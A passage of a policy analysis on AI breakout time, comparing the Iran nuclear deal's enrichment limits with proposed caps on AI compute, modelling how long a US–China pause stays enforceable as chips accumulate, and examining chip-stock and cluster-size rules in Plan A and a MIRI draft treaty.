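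Speed matters as much as access. A rival that discovers a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gets "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. He wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and gradually increasing penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. He also accepts that training compute will not remain a good indicator forever, since models can gain abilities by using more compute when they answer.

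A duty to declare runs wouldn't lengthen a breakout, because a state that meant to cheat would not declare its runs. It would let monitors set aside the declared runs and concentrate on the rest. But detection would still have to get faster as the chip stock grew, unless something else kept breakouts slow.

### How the Iran deal bought a year

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran reached in 2015 with the United States and five other powers, is the one full precedent for capping civilian capacity in order to gain warning time. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The same centrifuges can do both, so a country with a civilian enrichment plant already has some of what it needs to make a bomb.

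When the negotiations began, Iran could have made enough uranium for one bomb within weeks. The American negotiators had instructions to extend this time to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The usual estimate of the time needed rose to two to three months after an interim agreement made Iran stop enriching to 20 percent and dilute or convert the uranium it had at that level.

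Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections, set out the arithmetic for the Washington Institute in March 2015. It takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, to turn natural uranium into material for one bomb. Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, and the best of these did about one unit a year each. So

breakout time = 5,000 / (9,000 × 1) = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months

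This has the same form as the formula for an AI project's run time. But Iran also had a large stock of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent, which cut the time to three months. By these figures, reaching 3.5 percent takes more than half the effort of reaching 90 percent. Applying Heinonen's figures to each combination of machines and stock shows why the deal limited both.

| Centrifuges running | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from a large 3.5 percent stock |
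|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6.7 months | 3 months |
| 5,060 | 11.9 months | 5.3 months |

The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium for ten years with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, the least capable type. For fifteen years, it also limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and the stock to 300 kilograms of uranium gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Washington Institute reports that Iran had previously held 7,154 kilograms at that level. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA counts 25 as enough for a bomb. This stock would shorten the 11.9-month figure a little, but many centrifuges did less than one unit a year, which would lengthen it. The official estimate was a year or slightly more.

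The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* points out that the text of the deal did not require a year. It set limits that inspectors could check, and the negotiators had worked out how much time those limits would give. An AI treaty would presumably do the same, but it would also have to account for work already done. A trained model is like a stock of enriched uranium, because a state that starts with one can skip the compute that went into it. A cap on chips alone would resemble the case in the lower right-hand cell of the table.

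Critics doubted the one-year breakout estimate from the start. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) warned that inspectors might not be able to rule out undeclared centrifuges. It also objected that, with so many centrifuges running, the estimate depended on keeping the uranium stockpile small. Defense One answers the first objection by arguing that a breakout using only secret sites would take much longer.

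### What happened after 2018

The limits held at first, then broke down for political reasons. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 IAEA inspectors found Iran exceeding the limits. In February 2021, Iran also stopped the additional monitoring that the deal required, according to the Congressional Research Service. American officials estimated the breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022 and probably less than one week in May 2025. Returning to the old limits would no longer have restored the full year of breakout time, the Congressional Research Service reports, probably because Iran had since learned to build better centrifuges.

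For about three years, Iran was a week or so away from having enough uranium for a bomb, and its rivals neither saw it produce that uranium nor went to war over how close it was. One reason may be that the uranium would still have to be made into a weapon. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb, according to a Reuters story carried in Aaj TV's *US intelligence*. AI may not offer this second delay, since a state can copy and use a finished model at once.

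In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. American intelligence then extended its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb to between nine months and a year. UN sanctions returned in September, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. In June Washington and Tehran signed a preliminary agreement to end that war, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that any Iranian pledge not to build a bomb would need very strong verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026).

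There has been little verification. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also has not been able to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Grossi has said could be enough for ten bombs. Iran maintains that talks about monitoring cannot proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

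*Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, by Stephen N R, reports that in mid-November a deputy foreign minister suggested that requests for access might be a way of assessing how well American weapons had worked. Nobody has verified a move towards a bomb since the inspections stopped, but one can't be ruled out.

This is an uncomfortable precedent for MAIM. The attacks probably lengthened the time Iran would need, but its rivals also lost the inspectors who could have warned them of the next attempt. A state that bombed a data centre under an AI agreement might likewise lose access to all the other sites. Covert sabotage might avoid this until it was discovered.

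### How often inspectors have to look

The IAEA sets its deadlines for detecting a diversion of nuclear material according to how quickly a state could use the material in a bomb. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. Under the one-month goal, inspectors should have checked Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium about seventeen times between the June 2025 bombing and November 2026.

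An AI agreement could borrow this principle. If inspectors visited every 30 days, a government could begin its breakout just after they left. By the next visit, rivals in the worked example would have 319 of the 349 days left with one million chips, 59 of 89 with ten million, and 33 of 63 with a hundred million. With yearly visits, the whole breakout could take place between two inspections, even with one million chips.

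Thirty-three days is very little time to confirm the violation, decide on a response and act. For Iran, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that a breakout of roughly four weeks or less would be too fast to stop. If the same held for AI, monthly inspections would leave a margin of about five days at a hundred million chips. More frequent inspections or continuous monitoring could recover most of the month lost between inspections, and might be easier to obtain than a smaller chip stock.

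### Where the comparison fails

Iran could freeze its enrichment capacity at little economic cost. Its working power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium from Russia, so it did not need the centrifuges to generate electricity. AI chips serve paying customers, so a freeze would cost revenue immediately, and more with every year of growth it prevented. Iran was also a single, much weaker state facing six powers that could offer relief from sanctions. No country or group of countries has that kind of leverage over both the United States and China.

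NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, that states compete for it through chips, factories, skilled people and energy, and that counting and capping weapons was never meant for such a contest. The objection seems too strong against a compute cap, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count as they counted centrifuges, but it is more persuasive about how to interpret the count.

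Physics determines how much enrichment work a bomb requires, so the amount does not fall from year to year. Iran could shorten its breakout time by building better centrifuges, but it could not find a way to make a bomb with a third as much enrichment work. Algorithmic progress does give AI developers savings of that kind, by reducing the compute they need to reach a given capability.

There is also no agreed amount of compute that corresponds to 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. At the speed in the worked example, a million H100-equivalents would reach the lowest limit in 42 minutes and the highest in 29 days. The proposals differ partly because some aim to leave a wider safety margin. Negotiators of a compute cap would have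 to start from a guess at C, unlike those of the Iran deal, who could calculate a number of centrifuges from the uranium needed for a bomb.

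## Does a pause stay enforceable while chips keep accumulating?

The Iran deal capped the number of centrifuges, but under a pause in AI development, companies might stop making their models more capable while still buying chips to serve customers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, partly to test Plan A, the US-Chinese deal proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

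Gan gives dates for how quickly the time to respond to cheating shrinks. The dates come from an illustrative calibration, with some inputs chosen by Gan and others taken from the AI Futures Project's guesses. In the model, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own development rather than sabotaging the rival.

### The follower's two sources of progress

The model has a leader and a follower. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up as AI models improve, because they help with the research. Its speed also rises with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example of automated research. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity, the part of research speed that depends on compute, doubles every twelve.

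The follower can do its own research or learn from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan fits δ and the speed of the follower's own research to the AI Futures Project's guesses that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In the fitted model, δ is 10.6 percent, and 81 percent of the follower's progress at first comes from diffusion. The 81 percent follows from those guesses, and nobody has measured it.

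If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but chips accumulate, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips for its own research. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.61 months if it waits a year, and 5.74 months if it waits two. Over those two years, compute grows sixteenfold and research capacity fourfold, but the catch-up time falls by only about half because extra chips do not speed up diffusion.

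Gan defines the leader's response window as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The main example sets the restart time to zero. The window opens when the cheating begins, even if no one can detect it yet, so it is closer to breakout time than to warning time.

An inspection standard that is good enough at first can therefore fail later. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breakout that starts on the first day of the pause, the leader still has two months left. If the breakout starts a year in, the follower has overtaken the leader by the time inspectors discover it. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or ending the pause earlier.

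### What both countries would pay for monitoring

Gan then asks whether two governments would agree to a pause and keep to it. Each can comply or secretly advance, and the calibration assigns the same values to both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

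These values combine survival, control over AI, the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. For example, survival is worth 1 and full control is worth 4. If both countries pause, each expects half the control, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and costs of 0.2, so the value is 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a race.

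Monitoring changes this. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheating country, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and a country that is caught ends up in the race, worth 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

There is also an upper limit on m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m per country. Neither country will accept m above 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556, because racing would then be better. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

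The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. At month 24 it would take 0.0667 findings per month, and each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. The date moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
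|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement does not break down in month 31.8, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and a breakout that began after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. A race remains a possible outcome throughout, so the model does not predict that two governments would reach an agreement whenever one could hold.

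The monitoring in this example is also quite weak. At the start, a rate of 0.0319 findings per month is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but it catches only 32 percent of breakouts in time. A government that feared superintelligence would probably want better odds. Catching 90 percent in time at the start would take 0.19 findings per month, over three times the most that either country would accept.

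### Closely matched rivals have less time

In Gan, the leader has far more compute than the follower, and the agreement ends sooner if they are closer. Gan varies this by giving the follower more research capacity and less diffusion, so that it starts six months behind and at the same speed as before. The follower's own research doesn't fade as the gap closes, and it gets faster as chips accumulate.

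| Follower's research capacity as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time at month 24 | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent (main example) | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
| 27 percent | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 8.0 |
| 42 percent | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.5 |
| 100 percent | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never |

The follower in the last row needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the one in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin.

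The follower in the main example is probably too weak to represent China. The follower's own research produces only as much as the leader could with 1.7 percent of its compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about 9 to 1, so China would have about 11 percent as much compute as the US. With square-root returns, that would give China about a third of the American research capacity, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. An agreement would then last between 2.5 and 8 months instead of 18.9, unless Chinese researchers got much less out of each chip.

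Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copying research secrets. By contrast, diffusion closes only about a tenth of the gap each month in Gan's calibration.

If the countries start with equal capability, a country that cheats is ahead immediately, so the response window as defined so far is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, and measures the lead by how much progress a full-speed programme would make in a given number of months from the start of the scale. If the first six months of progress would be decisive, no agreement can hold. If a decisive lead requires the first 12 months of progress, an agreement can hold until month 12.4. If it requires completing the whole scale, which takes 18 months at full speed, an agreement can hold until month 22.8.

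### What a cap on growth would do

Gan does not model a cap on compute, but the equation for equal rivals is easy to extend to one. The calculations below do this and are not from the paper. They assume that a lead is decisive once it equals the progress made in the first 12 months at full speed, and they leave the other inputs unchanged.

Let g be the growth rate of research capacity without a cap, ln 2 / 12 per month, and g' the rate under a cap. A programme that starts in month d of the pause and runs for w months has to do as much research as the uncapped programme does in its first 12 months:

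e^(g'd) × (e^(g'w) − 1) / g' = (e^(12g) − 1) / g

The length of the response window is therefore

w = (1/g') × ln[1 + (g'/g)(e^(12g) − 1)e^(−g'd)]

If compute does not grow at all, this becomes (e^(12g) − 1) / g, or 17.3 months, at every date.

| Compute during the pause | Window at the start | Window at month 12 | Window at month 24 | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
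| Doubles every six months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
| Grows 2.6-fold a year | 13.2 months | 8.9 months | 5.9 months | 19.6 |
| Doubles every twelve months | 14.0 months | 10.5 months | 7.7 months | 28.4 |
| Does not grow | 17.3 months | 17.3 months | 17.3 months | No limit |

A cap that lengthened the doubling time from six months to twelve would more than double the life of the agreement. It would lengthen even the first window, because the cheating country would gain fewer chips during its breakout. At month 24, the countries would need half as much monitoring to deter a breakout as they would without the cap.

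The 6.89-month threshold comes from a monitoring price that Gan made up. A simpler test is to ignore cost and assume that a rival needs three months to detect a breakout and respond. The warning window would stay longer than three months until month 29 if compute doubled every six months, and until month 59 if it doubled every twelve. By this test, a cap still adds a lot of time but is less urgent.

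The benefit is much larger than the 8 days of American run time in the earlier single-run example, because Gan's breakout is a research programme that would take a year if it began at the start of the pause. The model also includes no conversion time.

Six months is a fast doubling time for a baseline. The second row uses the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Li found, and at that rate the uncapped agreement lasts seven months longer. Growth may slow further without any treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons: larger projects take longer to build, and investors will probably want to see returns before they commit to the next one. A pause might itself discourage chip purchases, which Gan acknowledges but does not model.

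Compute would also grow more slowly during Plan A's pause, which runs from 2035 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes figures that have Plan A's compute doubling every one to three years from 2034. If it doubled every year, an agreement between equals would last about 28 months according to the formula, less than half of the planned five years. If it doubled every three years, the agreement could last the whole pause.

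All of these figures assume that the cap also limits the secret programme. If a country hid chips from the inspectors, its rivals would have less time than the table shows.

A cap on chips would also delay a follower less if it mostly copies. In Gan's main example, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Better security at the leading laboratories might therefore delay the follower more at first than slower chip growth would, although this advantage would shrink as the follower's stock grew.

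### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the results are very sensitive to the stakes. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of 50 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement in the main example would last until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

A higher risk of catastrophe can make a pause harder to enforce. The game assumes a 40 percent risk in a race, but Gan's simulation of the scenario gives 80 percent. With a risk that high, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, so the agreement can hold only from then until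 month 10.4.

The underlying 75 percent risk for a full-speed programme comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers it as an example and stresses how uncertain it is. If Gan lowers the figure to 25 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once. So 18.9 and 28.4 months are not reliable estimates of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because it depends only on more compute making a secret programme faster.

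**Frozen algorithms.** Gan assumes that only the number of chips changes during a compliant pause. The AI Futures Project expects that people would keep finding ways to run models with less compute, even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers. If efficiency improves threefold a year, and the formula counts this as extra compute, a complete freeze on chips leaves a window of 5.1 months at month 24 instead of 17.3, and the agreement can hold only until month 16.6. Without a cap, the window is 1.3 months and the agreement can hold only until month 5.2. The freeze therefore still helps a great deal, but it no longer keeps the window from shrinking.

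That may be too pessimistic if a cap also slows the search for better methods, as the transformer experiments suggested it might. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. But their model rules out progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, which is the kind of breakout that states in a deterrence regime have most reason to fear.

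A treaty could try to restrict the research directly, as the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does, or it could keep adjusting the limit. *AI breakout time* argues that a pause should define its threshold by how long a skilled team would need for a breakout, rather than by a fixed number of chips or training run size. The threshold would then tighten as methods improved, but governments would have to agree on each new estimate.

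Better methods also make a breakout harder to find. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) suggests that every policy may have a breaking point, a size below which a forbidden training run can't be caught. Gan's model has no such point, because the cost of finding a secret programme doesn't depend on how many chips it needs.

**Square-root returns.** The assumption that four times the compute doubles research speed is plausible but uncertain. Parrack similarly suggests that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, but this is also a rough estimate. The table shows the response window at month 24 under stronger and weaker returns, again assuming equal rivals and frozen algorithms.

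| Compute needed to double research speed | Compute doubles every six months | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.5 months | 26.0 months |
| Four times as much | 3.9 months | 17.3 months |
| Sixteen times as much | 6.5 months | 14.3 months |

A freeze preserves about two years of warning time if research speed is proportional to compute, but less than eight months if extra compute speeds up research very little. So a government that thinks ideas matter far more than chips has less reason to want a cap.

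**Temporary overtaking.** The main example treats the pause as lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen capability, but the follower may still not reach the end of the scale first. In Gan's calibration, the leader finishes first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the 36 months are over. This is because the follower can no longer copy the leader once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. An early breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to develop a weapon or attack the leader's data centres.

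The leader recovers so quickly because of the chips it bought during the pause. Those chips let it make progress in 3.6 months that would have taken 18 months at the start, which is why Forethought calls accumulated compute "dry tinder". If compute had doubled only once a year, the same progress would take 9.7 months. A cap would therefore also slow the race after a pause fails or expires, an effect the dates for an agreement do not reflect.

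Gan also makes the doubtful assumption that a follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and the progress of the first 12 months is decisive, the agreement in the main example lasts until month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The weaker country is then the first to run out of time to respond. China could hardly ignore this, because the United States has far more chips.

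Gan subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff for pausing, but this does not account for chips that companies could not buy. Suppose that limiting compute to one doubling a year reduces each country's payoff by another 0.1 for as long as both comply. Cooperation is then worth less, so the countries are more tempted to cheat and are willing to do less monitoring. The last date in the growth-cap table falls from month 28.4 to month 19.3. If the reduction is about 0.18, or 12 percent of what each country gains from cooperating, the date falls to about month 12, and the cap does not extend the agreement at all. Gan does not tie these units to money, so a government can't use the model to determine whether the revenue it would give up is above or below that level.

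## How would caps on chip stocks and cluster size work?

A cap on the chip stock and a cap on cluster size affect different terms in the breakout formula. A stock cap limits N × p, the combined top speed of all the chips a state could divert, so it keeps run time from falling. A cluster cap limits how many chips can work on one job. A state that wanted a bigger machine would have to bring chips together first, which would lengthen conversion time, or run the job across several clusters over slow links, which would lower u, the share of their top speed that the chips achieve. Neither cap directly changes C, the amount of calculation the project takes.

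Two proposals work out most of the details. One is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026), in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The other is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both teams mainly want to keep AI development safe, so some of their rules do little for warning time.

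### Choosing a unit and counting what exists

A cap on chip stocks needs a unit that owners can't game. The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or a "total processing performance" of 15,824. This score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so its score stays the same.

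The MIRI researchers count speed because they think it matters more for training than memory does. Speed is a weaker measure for a cap that also has to limit automated research, because capacity for running AI agents has been growing faster than raw speed. Such a cap could measure both and use the higher figure.

Authorities then have to find the chips. Under the MIRI draft, they would start with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips and could be used to break the rules soonest. The draft would ban training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more.

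| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | When authorities would have registered clusters this large | Time such a cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

Owners would have to report their clusters, and authorities would check the reports against sales records, electricity data and interviews with technicians. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre and could hide one. Sales records would miss smuggled chips, and the researchers think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China that way. Their timetable conflicts with their treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

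The AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Koopmanschap and Barten were less optimistic. They estimated that a million chips, about 5 percent of the stock at the time, were unexplained. But they worked from public information, while governments could also demand customer records.

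The missing 1.5 percent matters more as the stock grows. China has about 5 million H100-equivalents, so it could hide 75,000, and those would take more than ten years to complete the worked example's run of 10^28 FLOP. If its stock grew 2.6-fold a year until the middle of 2029, 1.5 percent would be about 800,000, which could complete the same run in about a year. The MIRI researchers likewise argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. An early cap would therefore limit how many chips inspectors miss, even if they never got better at finding them.

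The AI Futures Project estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better methods could shorten this considerably. If C fell threefold a year, the owner of 75,000 hidden chips would finish soonest by waiting a little over two years and then running them for eleven months, for a total of about three years instead of ten. Plan A makes better methods easier for a hidden project to obtain because it requires companies to publish their AI research.

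### Controlling factories, sales and scrap

New chips are easier to count than old ones because few plants make them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 fabrication plants. They would rather track chips from production than look only for data centres, since a state could build data centres in secret.

Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips to register with the government and accept inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another essay on Alexander's blog, compares this with how the United States regulates addictive medicines. A buyer would also need permission to resell chips. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory through testing and packaging to installation. Any plant they could not track would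 have to stop making AI chips.

Some of this already exists. According to the same essay, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identity and physical security, and to have an outside laboratory confirm that chips are no faster than reported. The rules were part of a policy for selling certain chips to China. A cap in H100-equivalents would need the same laboratory test for every model of chip.

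Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need approval from both the United States and China to buy the machines that make them. The rule for machines is stricter because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country after it left the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking and transfer controls would keep working even if the rules covered very small clusters, although a few chips are easier to steal in transit than many. They consider a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible today.

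The draft's only limit on the total number of chips is a clause that lets its governing council cap yearly production, while leaving enough for replacements and modest expansion. The council at first consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either country could keep production unlimited by refusing to agree. A deterrence regime would be safer if it started with a limit and required consensus to raise it.

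If chips lasted five years, owners of a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents would need about 11 million new ones a year to keep it constant, or about a third of estimated sales in 2026. Inspectors would also have to watch old chips, because an owner could report working chips as broken, buy replacements and keep both. The draft therefore counts every broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and forbids owners from selling the parts without permission.

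The most extreme stock cap would remove all the chips and the factories that make them. The MIRI researchers think a state might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence, and that everyone could see the rebuilding. They decided against this cap because they believe inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because people would lose the AI services they already use.

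### How fast Plan A lets compute grow

Plan A limits new compute through a cap-and-trade scheme, in which a government fixes the total and sells permits that companies can trade. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in the scenario use this scheme to hold compute growth to one doubling a year, and that the proceeds fund a dividend for citizens.

The limit still allows fast growth. In the plan's compute supplement, which Forethought quotes, the stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then doubles every one to three years. The table starts with a stock that could finish the worked example's run in 289 days and applies each growth rate for three years, assuming that methods do not improve.

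| Growth of compute | Size of the stock after three years | Run time after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 289 days |
| Plan A 2034–40, low end (1.26-fold a year) | 2 times | 145 days |
| Plan A 2034–40, high end (twofold a year) | 8 times | 36 days |
| Recent growth (2.6-fold a year) | 18 times | 16 days |
| Plan A 2030–33 (fivefold a year) | 126 times | 2 days |

In its first years, Plan A lets compute grow faster than it does now, so run time would almost disappear. The AI Futures Project accepts this and relies on each country being able to destroy or switch off the other's chips. A state that wanted to preserve warning time could use the same permits but issue far fewer of them.

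Plan A ties its dividend to compute, and the payment rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as production grows. Voters who received it would have a strong reason to oppose a tighter cap, so tightening the cap might be difficult.

Forethought suggests banning new compute and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software, which is the opposite of Plan A. Forethought sees two drawbacks. Very large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read, and new methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Forethought still leans towards starting this way, because governments could add chips later if the approach failed, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres that people had come to depend on.

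This order also seems better for preserving warning time, although even slow software progress would lower C for everyone, including cheaters. The AI Futures Project is open to the idea. Its list of open questions, *additional research for plan a*, mentions a version that would limit AI capabilities mainly by limiting compute and says this version would be easier to enforce.

### Phones and laptops

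Plan A's main rules exclude consumer devices because each one is weak and the links between them are slow. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could use in secret.

If output seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, Plan A would also require permits for consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they couldn't train AI. Redesigned chips would need no permits. Ordinary growth would bring output to that level in the mid-2030s, according to the essay on chip regulation, but an AI-driven boom could do so sooner.

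Output alone is probably the wrong trigger. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the 5 to 10 percent of devices would become 0.2 to 0.4 percent after three years, even if production did not increase. The trigger would have to account for better methods, and redesign would have to start well before it was needed, because people keep old computers for years.

### The MIRI draft's training limits

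The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Further training of models that existed before the agreement is limited to 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 FLOP limit is well below current practice, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and leading models have used over a hundred times as much.

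*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same upper limit as MIRI's, and regulating those above 10^21. States would have to report large concentrations of chips, but there was no limit on how many they could own. They would review the limits every year and were expected to lower them as methods improved. If methods improved threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP in November 2025 could achieve what took 9 × 10^24 two years earlier, which would make MIRI's limit effectively looser than the 2023 one.

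Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to end such an agreement by raising the limit in steps as development becomes safer. Until then, they would have to keep lowering it just to hold capabilities constant.

Because a training limit does not slow chips down, a large cluster could still pass 10^24 FLOP within hours, and inspectors would have to notice a forbidden run almost at once. The limit does help by keeping the best legal model weak, which leaves a cheater with more work to do.

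### Why sixteen chips?

To enforce these limits, the MIRI draft requires owners to register any "covered chip cluster" and place it under monitoring. A covered chip cluster is a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of processing speed, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job.

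The original definition was based only on speed. MIRI added the memory limit in 2026 to make it harder to spread training over many small sites (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). Distributed training weakens any limit on cluster size, and the new definition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

One reader objected that a limit of 16 chips was too strict. At half their top speed, 16 chips would take 1,981 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known run. Models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader suggested allowing about 64 chips. Even if training methods became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would still take about 50 years to match a leading model.

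The authors replied that the relevant number was their own limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller. They also assumed the chips would compute with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed. At that speed, sixteen chips would reach the limit in two years.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI wants a wide margin for error and expects methods to improve in the year or two before an agreement could take effect. It admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 chips.

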